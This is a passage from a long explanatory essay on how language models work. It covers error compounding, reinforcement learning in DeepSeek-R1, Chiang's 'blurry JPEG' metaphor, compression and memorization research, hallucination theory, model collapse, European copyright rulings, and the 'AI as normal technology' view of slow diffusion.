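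Another reply is that few tokens matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. They propose that errors on these "key" tokens decide whether a long answer is right, while the error rate on the rest falls towards zero. This is plausible, but a small share of key tokens isn't enough to make long answers reliable. If 90 tokens in every 1,000 are key and each has a 1.1% chance of a fatal error, a 1,000-token answer is right only 37% of the time, and that chance still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. The reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, reasoning that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet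 measured all the quantities in their formula together.

Early mistakes can also cause later ones, since a wrong figure near the start may mislead the model. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a formula in which the failure rate at step *t* is *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the rate with a clean context and *c* is the effect of earlier errors. With both set at 0.1%, the failure rate nearly triples over 1,000 steps. The formula's parameters are not fitted to data either. If errors are not independent, LeCun's conclusion could therefore be too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough, and only measurements can show which.

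Even if LeCun were right about a single answer, developers can sample several and take the most common. Wrong answers tend to differ while right ones agree, so the most common answer is often right even when most attempts are wrong. In one experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues describe, this method raised a model's score on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 points without further training. The method doesn't help when a model lacks a fact, because the model then tends to give the same wrong answer every time.

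*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) identifies a problem in training instead. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, not from its own output, and this can teach it a shortcut. For example, a model might be given a map in which several roads lead out from a town and be trained to list the stops on the way to a given village. Because it always sees the correct stops so far, it can find nearly every next stop by looking up what comes after the last one. Only the choice of road at the start requires looking ahead, and the model may never learn to make it. In experiments with puzzles like this, models picked the road no better than chance, so they failed at the first step, before errors could accumulate.

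In a later debate with the physicist and Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun based his argument mainly on the physical world. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. This may be a good reason to build other systems for robots, but it has little bearing on how well a language model can write a program or a proof.

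### Why the task doesn't settle the mechanism

The main objection to "just autocomplete" is that we can know what a system was trained to do without knowing how it does it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, in a conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the name. To do this well, Sutskever argued, the model has to have understood the story.

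The example shows that predicting the next word can be as hard as any problem people write about, but it doesn't show that a given model has solved the problem. The model's training data could have included a review that gave the ending away. That one word also has very little effect on the training loss. If there are six suspects, guessing evenly among them adds ln 6, or about 1.79, to the total loss, which is less than 0.00002 per token in a novel of 100,000 tokens. A model can therefore predict well on average and still be bad at working out who did it. But the web contains many passages in which reasoning improves prediction a little, and together they may well be enough to teach a model to reason.

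In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe the "redescription fallacy": arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because all it does is calculate statistics, multiply matrices or predict tokens. A brain can be described as cells exchanging signals, but that doesn't mean it can't do arithmetic. The critic has to show that such operations could not produce the capacity. Rejecting the fallacious argument doesn't prove that a model has the capacity, which has to be tested by experiment.

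Scott Alexander's version, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), is that critics confuse levels. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, but someone working on a sum is not thinking about either. He also describes what researchers at Anthropic found when they studied how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks. The model tracks its position in the line along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and rotates the curve to compare that position with the line's length. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction in the most literal sense, and yet the mechanism turned out to be a kind of counting. (Anthropic's researchers have also reported a model settling on a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.)

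Alexander's analogy with evolution is a good argument against inferring a model's mechanism from its task, but it can't establish his further claim that the structures inside people and models alike "look like good, normal thinking". The analogy is also compatible with everything McCoy and colleagues found. One of their own examples is the human back, which aches partly because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so evolutionary history explains some human ailments even though people are not "just quadrupeds".

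### Which model the phrase describes

Kelsey Piper's 2026 article in The Argument argues instead that next-token prediction describes only the pretrained model. To demonstrate, she ran a version of GPT-2 with no post-training on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued her sentence as though it came from a history book, describing a president who resigned "under fire" and an election to Congress in 1887. When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor's letters. A current chatbot wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880.

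GPT-2, which Piper concedes is a very weak model, makes the contrast look bigger than it is. A stronger pretrained model will often answer a question if the prompt looks like a document in which answers follow questions. Piper also asks how a chatbot could write deliberately surprising text on request if it only ever produced the most likely token. But surprising text is what one should expect after a request for it, so this isn't much of a test.

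One of her readers objected that every language model predicts tokens at every stage, and that further training merely shifts the predictions. This is true of the procedure, but the word "predict" is misleading after reinforcement learning, because the model's probabilities no longer only estimate how a document would continue.

Chess shows the difference between predicting text and earning a reward. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats each move as a token and a game as a sentence. A model that learns to predict the moves in amateurs' games should predict their blunders too, while one rewarded for winning should learn to avoid even common blunders.

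### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented example of such training is DeepSeek's R1, which the company described in a January 2025 report. Its researchers trained V3-Base, a pretrained model, by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers, to produce an experimental version called R1-Zero. They gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and software rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

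The model attempted each problem several times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which four are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The software scores each attempt by its distance from the average in standard deviations, which gives +1.73 to the correct attempts and −0.58 to the wrong ones. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Each score applies to a whole attempt and doesn't identify which steps were good. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

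DeepSeek tested the models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. V3-Base solved 15.6% of the problems per attempt and R1-Zero solved 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example answers and further rounds of training to produce the finished R1, which scored 79.8%. V3-Base's pretraining data may have included the contest problems from the web, but that would have helped the model's score before reinforcement learning as well as after.

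R1-Zero's answers also grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and more of them corrected an earlier step. This counts against LeCun's argument. With a fatal error rate of 0.1% per token, a model would get fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers right. To get 71% of them right, it would need a rate of no more than about 0.007%. LeCun's formula allows a rate that low, but then it no longer supports his prediction that long answers are hopeless.

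### New abilities or old ones

Sutskever told Huang in 2023 that the second stage of training communicates to a model what its developers want it to be, and doesn't teach it new knowledge. Piper believes that almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pretraining. The R1 scores don't show who is right, because a model that answers correctly more often may simply have become more consistent.

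Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if a model got it right at least once in *k* attempts, a measure called pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The following invented example has two problems.

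| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model looks three times as good on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained ones overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

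If they are right, Piper gives post-training too much credit. But their result also means that predicting text was enough to produce a system that could occasionally solve hard contest problems, so it doesn't help anyone who says "just autocomplete" to dismiss a model.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model from Alibaba with rewards handed out at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from habits the model already had. Random rewards did not work on models from Meta, which suggests that researchers should be wary of generalizing from one family of models.

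Critics of Yue and colleagues replied that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning in some of the solutions to hard problems. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME however many attempts they allowed. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgements were.

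Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), they used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model never solved in repeated attempts. The gains were smallest where the original was already good. This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, though the original model had already been trained on R1's answers and so was not a pure text predictor.

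These findings conflict less than they seem to. A short course of training on familiar mathematics may well do little more than sharpen skills the model already has, while long training on unfamiliar puzzles can build new skills from small successes. Most of the experiments used small models that anyone can download, and commercial developers train theirs for much longer, so outsiders can't tell from these results how much of a leading chatbot's ability comes from pretraining.

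## The blurry JPEG: a compressed copy of the web

The blurry JPEG is a metaphor for what pretraining leaves in a model's parameters. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) develops it from a story about a photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house. The original labelled the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13.

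Modern copiers scan a page, compress the scan and print from the compressed file. To save space, the Xerox machine stored a single copy of parts of the page that looked alike, including the three labels. Chiang blamed the trouble on the sharpness of the print. Readers would have noticed if the number were smudged, but a crisp 14.13 looked like a real measurement.

Compression is *lossless* if software can recover the original exactly, and *lossy* if it can recover only an approximation. People use lossless compression for text and computer programs, where one wrong character can be disastrous. They often use lossy compression for music and photographs, and JPEG is a common lossy format for photographs.

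Chiang then imagined someone who is about to lose the internet forever and has a private server with room for only 1% of the text on the web. A lossy program could store statistical regularities in the text instead of the words. The owner could no longer look up an exact quotation, but could ask questions and get the gist. Chiang thought this described ChatGPT quite well. The loss of detail doesn't show because the answers are grammatical.

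He explained hallucinations in the same way. Image software interpolates a missing pixel by estimating it from the pixels on either side, and ChatGPT fills gaps in what it has stored with plausible text. If 99% of the original is gone, much of the reconstruction will be invented. He also regarded ChatGPT's playful responses as interpolation, such as a description of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

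### Failed arithmetic

Chiang took seriously the idea that good compression might require understanding. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, because he believes the best compressor would have to understand the text. Chiang's own example was a file of a million sums. The shortest way to store it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also solve sums that aren't in the file.

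Chiang argued that GPT-3 had not learned the principles of arithmetic, because its accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1, even though the web contains many explanations of carrying. He concluded that GPT-3 had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and that the same was probably true of subjects such as economics, where the approximation is harder to notice. He thought chatbots impress people because they rephrase their sources, which teachers take as a sign of understanding in students. Lossy compression therefore looks smarter than lossless compression, which would reproduce the sources word for word.

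This was a fair reading of GPT-3. But if failing to carry the 1 shows that a model hasn't found the rule, then reliable success on large, unfamiliar sums is evidence that it has found it, and models now do mathematics far beyond addition. Elementary failures can also have other causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and across ten attempts it answered either 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and counted one D. The necessary knowledge was available, but V3 needed a better procedure for using it.

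### Why prediction is compression

Language models and compression are linked mathematically. It takes three binary digits, or bits, to tell eight equally likely tokens apart, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A token with a probability of 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits to encode. In general, a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so likely tokens need fewer bits than surprising ones.

In the invented ferry sentence, "noon" has a probability of 50% and takes 1 bit to encode. "Eight" takes 1.74 bits, "dawn" 2.74 and "random" 4.32. If these probabilities are accurate, the average length is 1.65 bits, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives all four words the same length. The pretraining penalty, −ln *p*, is the same quantity in different units, and dividing it by ln 2, about 0.69, converts it into bits. A developer who lowers this penalty therefore shortens the compressed file that the model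 could make from the text.

Arithmetic coding allows for fractions of a bit by turning a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. Each possible next token gets a stretch of that range as wide as its probability, so "noon" gets 0 to 0.5, "eight" gets 0.5 to 0.8, and so on. If the text continues with "eight", the software divides that stretch among the tokens that could follow. "O'clock", with a probability of 0.6, gets 0.5 to 0.68. The binary digits 100 cover the numbers from 0.5 up to 0.625, which all lie within this stretch, so three bits are enough to record both tokens. Anyone with the same model can divide the range in the same way and recover the text exactly.

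In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They compared it with the general-purpose program gzip, the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Photographs | Recorded speech | Wikipedia text, counting the model's size |
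|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so it may have memorized some of what it was compressing. Its results on photographs and speech are more surprising, because its developers trained it mainly on text. Delétang and colleagues attribute these results to the model's ability to pick up patterns in a piece of data as it processes it. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech.

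This kind of compression is lossless, whereas Chiang's is lossy. Delétang and colleagues used the model to make a compressed file and read it back, while Chiang treated the model itself as the file. He wrote that models like ChatGPT can't compete for Hutter's prize partly because they don't reproduce text exactly. They can do so with arithmetic coding, and the bigger obstacle is their size, because the prize also counts the decompression program. The last column of the table shows how large this obstacle is. Chinchilla needs 140 gigabytes of parameters to compress one gigabyte of text.

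Delétang and colleagues also applied the equivalence in reverse, using gzip as a generator by treating a continuation as likely if it added few bits to the file. Its continuations of photographs were much noisier than Chinchilla's, though neither program produced coherent pictures. Both gzip and Chinchilla are compressors, so calling a system a compressor doesn't show how much it understands. How well it compresses may be more informative. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) argues that models' abilities rise linearly with how well they compress text.

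### How much fits in a model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so if a trained model can encode one of them in 100 bits, its parameters must hold the other 604. As the researchers added strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

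At this rate, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, or 1,900 times the model's capacity. Much of the text is redundant, but even if it could be compressed to 8.3% of its size, as Chinchilla did with Wikipedia, it would take up 5 terabytes, about 160 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only about 7 terabytes on disk. That is half a byte per token, which seems too little for uncompressed text, but even that is more than 200 times what the model can hold.

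The 32 gigabytes is an extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 20 million parameters to a model with 70 billion, 3,500 times as many. The figure also depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would give 7 gigabytes. But the error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that most of the detail in the training text can't be in the model. Chiang was right about that, and the hundred-to-one ratio he imagined was conservative.

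The comparison with a JPEG also fails because compressing one photograph harder doesn't make the file better at depicting other photographs. Language models showed a comparable improvement when Morris and colleagues trained them on real text. The models stored individual passages until they ran out of room. With more text, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every example has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

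### Whole books, stored sharply

Chiang wrote that someone looking for an exact sequence in ChatGPT would get only an approximation. This turned out to be false as a general claim about language models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

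They moved through each book in small steps, taking passages of 100 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching even 0.1% requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that they were not mistaking good guessing for memorization, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

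Most models had memorized very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Passages with at least a 1% chance of exact reproduction covered 91% of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta. Cooper and colleagues then gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the Harry Potter book's first line, and had it generate the most probable continuation. They added nothing else from the book except the chapter headings, and the model produced all 304 pages almost word for word.

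The book is only about half a megabyte of text, so a model with a capacity of 32 gigabytes has room for it. Popular books are also more likely to appear many times in the training data, in copies and quotations, and storing a repeated passage lowers the training penalty more than storing one that appears once. But models of similar size memorized very different amounts of the same book, so popularity isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist* by the 0.1% threshold, compared with about 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for an Alibaba model. Developers' training choices evidently matter too, and Cooper and colleagues mention that removing duplicates from the training text reduces memorization.

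A better picture might therefore be a photograph that is blank in most places, blurred in some and perfectly sharp in a few. Average memorization rates can obscure the sharp parts. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but could reproduce a whole novel.

### Facts the model never had

When Chiang called hallucinations compression artifacts, he implied that the training text contained the correct fact and the model lost it. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation that works even if the training text never contained the fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three wrong dates.

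Suppose a model's training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. A good predictor of text should give such statements about the right total probability, since they are a normal part of the language. But no pattern connects names with dates, so the model will usually put the wrong date in them. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

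Their exact lower bound on the error rate is

*s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *w* is the number of wrong answers available, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract only about one percentage point. Pretraining tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so a model trained on real text should make more mistakes.

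The bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the proof, finds no statistical reason why pretraining should cause errors about sums or about things the text mentions repeatedly, such as well-known books. Models make such errors anyway. Three popular chatbots gave three different wrong titles when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Loss of detail probably explains some of these cases. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in the training data, as one would expect if models store rare things poorly.

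Neither explanation makes hallucination unavoidable in a finished chatbot. Chiang wondered whether developers could remove fabrication but keep the harmless rephrasing. In principle they can, because a model can answer "I don't know", unlike the copier, which had no way to mark a label as unreadable. Kalai and colleagues note that a database attached to a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be of little use, and the practical difficulty is reducing errors without losing too many good answers.

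They blame the persistence of hallucinations largely on how people test models. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a required confidence *t* with each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering. Because this part of their argument doesn't depend on how models store information, it implies that two models with equally blurry memories could differ greatly in how often they make things up.

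Chiang ended by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. Many chatbots can now consult the original by searching the web. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also covers such models, which can still guess when a search turns up nothing.

### Chiang's test

A JPEG loses quality each time it is resaved, just as a photocopy does each time it is recopied. Chiang therefore predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep text generated by language models out of the training data for GPT-4. He suggested that a useful criterion of a model's quality might be "the willingness of a company to use the text that it ..." to train a new model. The analogy of lossy compression would no longer apply, he wrote, once models were "producing output that's as good as their input", which he suspected would take a major breakthrough.

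GPT-4 was a poor case for the test. According to its documentation, OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so there was hardly any ChatGPT text to exclude. The documentation also describes using GPT-4's own output to train it to hallucinate less.

The worry about copies of copies was sound. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare things disappear first because a sample can miss them. A word with a probability of 5% will be missing from a sample of 20 draws about 36% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. The damage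 was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models did not collapse if each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

Developers trained models on generated text despite this worry. In 2023 Microsoft trained a small programming model partly on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. According to Microsoft's 2024 technical report, generated text made up about 40% of the training mixture for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Phi-4 scored higher on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics than GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text. DeepSeek used its R1 pipeline to produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. Training one model on another's output is a form of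 distillation, and it is now standard practice.

By Chiang's own wording, the analogy has failed, because companies willingly train new models on the output of old ones, and the new model is sometimes better at the task than the old one.

DeepSeek, however, kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, and Microsoft selected and revised its generated text in several stages. Checking against a known answer adds information that was not in the old model's output, much as a clerk could correct the floor plan by measuring the rooms. Such checks are easy in mathematics and programming but hard for obscure facts. On a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored about 3%, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, partly because Microsoft had trained it to decline when unsure. The JPEG comparison remains a reasonable guide to what a model will remember about minor towns and forgotten novels, but a bad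 guide to how well it can learn to reason.

### Stored copies in court

Two European courts also considered whether a model contains copies of its training data, and they reached different conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025.

On 4 November, the High Court in London ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and the generator's outputs. One of its remaining arguments was that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into Britain. The judge rejected this because she found that the model's parameters did not store any of Getty's photographs. Getty won a narrow point about trademarks because some generated images included its watermark. In December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal her rejection of the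 infringing-copy argument.

A week after the London ruling, the Regional Court in Munich decided a case that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had brought against OpenAI over nine German songs. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not specific texts, and that users are responsible for what they prompt. Simply asking for a song's lyrics by title could produce large parts of them, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The court reasoned that so much text could not match by coincidence, and it did not require GEMA to show where in the model the lyrics were. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the judges held that parameters can be a reproduction even if they hold the text only as probability values. They also refused to apply the European exception for text and data mining, because it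 covers analysis and not a lasting copy.

OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (April 2026), the company maintains that the judges misunderstood the technology and that its models hold no copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

The Munich court returned to the subject in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. Suno must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026) and may no longer produce close imitations of six well-known songs without permission (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*). The judges compared Suno's model to a JPEG or an MP3 file (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). Chiang had suggested that blurriness might help companies avoid copyright infringement. The court concluded the opposite, and the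 comparison is hard to fault, since a JPEG of a photograph is still a copy even though it discards detail.

The rulings conflict on the law, but the evidence before the two courts also differed. In Munich, GEMA could show that the model output the lyrics, while Getty was no longer pursuing its claim about outputs. Results from Cooper and colleagues suggest that neither "the model stores copies" nor "the model stores only patterns" is true of all works, so a court has to consider a particular model and a particular book or song. Cooper and colleagues argue that this makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorization, since a model may contain one author's novel almost word for word and hardly any of another's.

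### Cultural and social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, keeps the idea of compression but drops the comparison with a faulty copy. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that people should stop thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They group these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered.

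Markets and bureaucracies also work by discarding detail. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a tax office reduces people's circumstances to a few categories on a form. We don't judge a price by how faithfully it copies the economy, because its usefulness depends on leaving almost everything out. Similarly, a model that condenses a vast amount of writing can help people find, combine and reword what others have written, even if it can't reproduce most of it.

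The comparison provides a better answer to Chiang's closing question than his own. Summaries are useful even when the original web is still available, because no one can read all of it. The comparison also raises questions that the JPEG image leaves out, such as who supplied the text, who profits from the summary and whose views it oversimplifies. Print and markets changed who held power, and societies built institutions such as publishers and regulators to deal with the results. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to need similar institutions.

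But their image is less reassuring about agency than it may seem. Markets and bureaucracies regularly produce outcomes that none of the people in them intended, so a social technology can still be hard to control. The image also fits pretraining better than the training that follows. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards from software that checked its answers, and those rewards did not summarize anything people had written.

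## Normal technology: AI as a tool that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, which they think people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. They predict that it will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and advise governments to base their policies on this view.

Narayanan and Kapoor present the idea of AI as normal technology as a worldview and don't try to answer every objection to it. They describe a future with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but decline to predict what comes afterwards, which they compare to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also leave out military AI, partly because so much of it is secret.

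### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new capability has little effect on the economy until people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganized their work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides this process into four stages and gives an example of each. The last column of the table summarizes the obstacles he and Kapoor describe.

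| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods with new capabilities | Large language models | Computing costs; a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Companies turn capabilities into applications | An AI code editor | Unreliability; lessons that only real use can teach |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Old habits; the time it takes to learn a product's weaknesses |
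| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and customs change | Extreme personalization | The need for many people to agree; regulation |

Their argument doesn't require invention to be slow, since they expect most benefits and harms to come from use.

The product stage is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. In a few hours, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. This process took over two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm.

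Tests of models can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and little of what lawyers do every day. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can seriously harm people. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly depended on diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

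Adaptation can take the longest because no single user can make it happen. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of not modernizing it are enormous.

A better model might not remove such delays. Suppose a building permit takes 100 days, 20 for an architect's drawings and 80 for consultation and review by officials. Software that produces the drawings instantly cuts the total to 80 days, and more intelligent software can't improve on that. In general, if AI eliminates a share *f* of the time, the whole process becomes at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or 1.25 times in this case. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI seldom speeds up the part of a job that causes the delay, because earlier software had already made the easy gains.

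But *f* might rise to 90% if officials let AI handle most of the review as well, and the permit would then take ten days. Much of the disagreement about slow diffusion is about how soon people will allow that.

### Electric motors in factories

Their main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the Stanford economist Paul David used to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 (Faster, Please!, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*) and opened a central power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, according to David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the productivity statistics showed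 no benefit until about 1920, nearly 40 years after Edison's first station.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and could arrange them in the order of the work instead of lining them up under the shafts. Owners had to work out by experiment how to lay out the factory, give workers more independence, and change hiring and training.

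David (1989) warned that the parallel between the dynamo and the computer would have many limitations if people took it literally. One limitation is that people can use a chatbot on devices they already own, whereas electrification required power stations, cables and motors, and a factory owner with a sound old building had good reason to wait.

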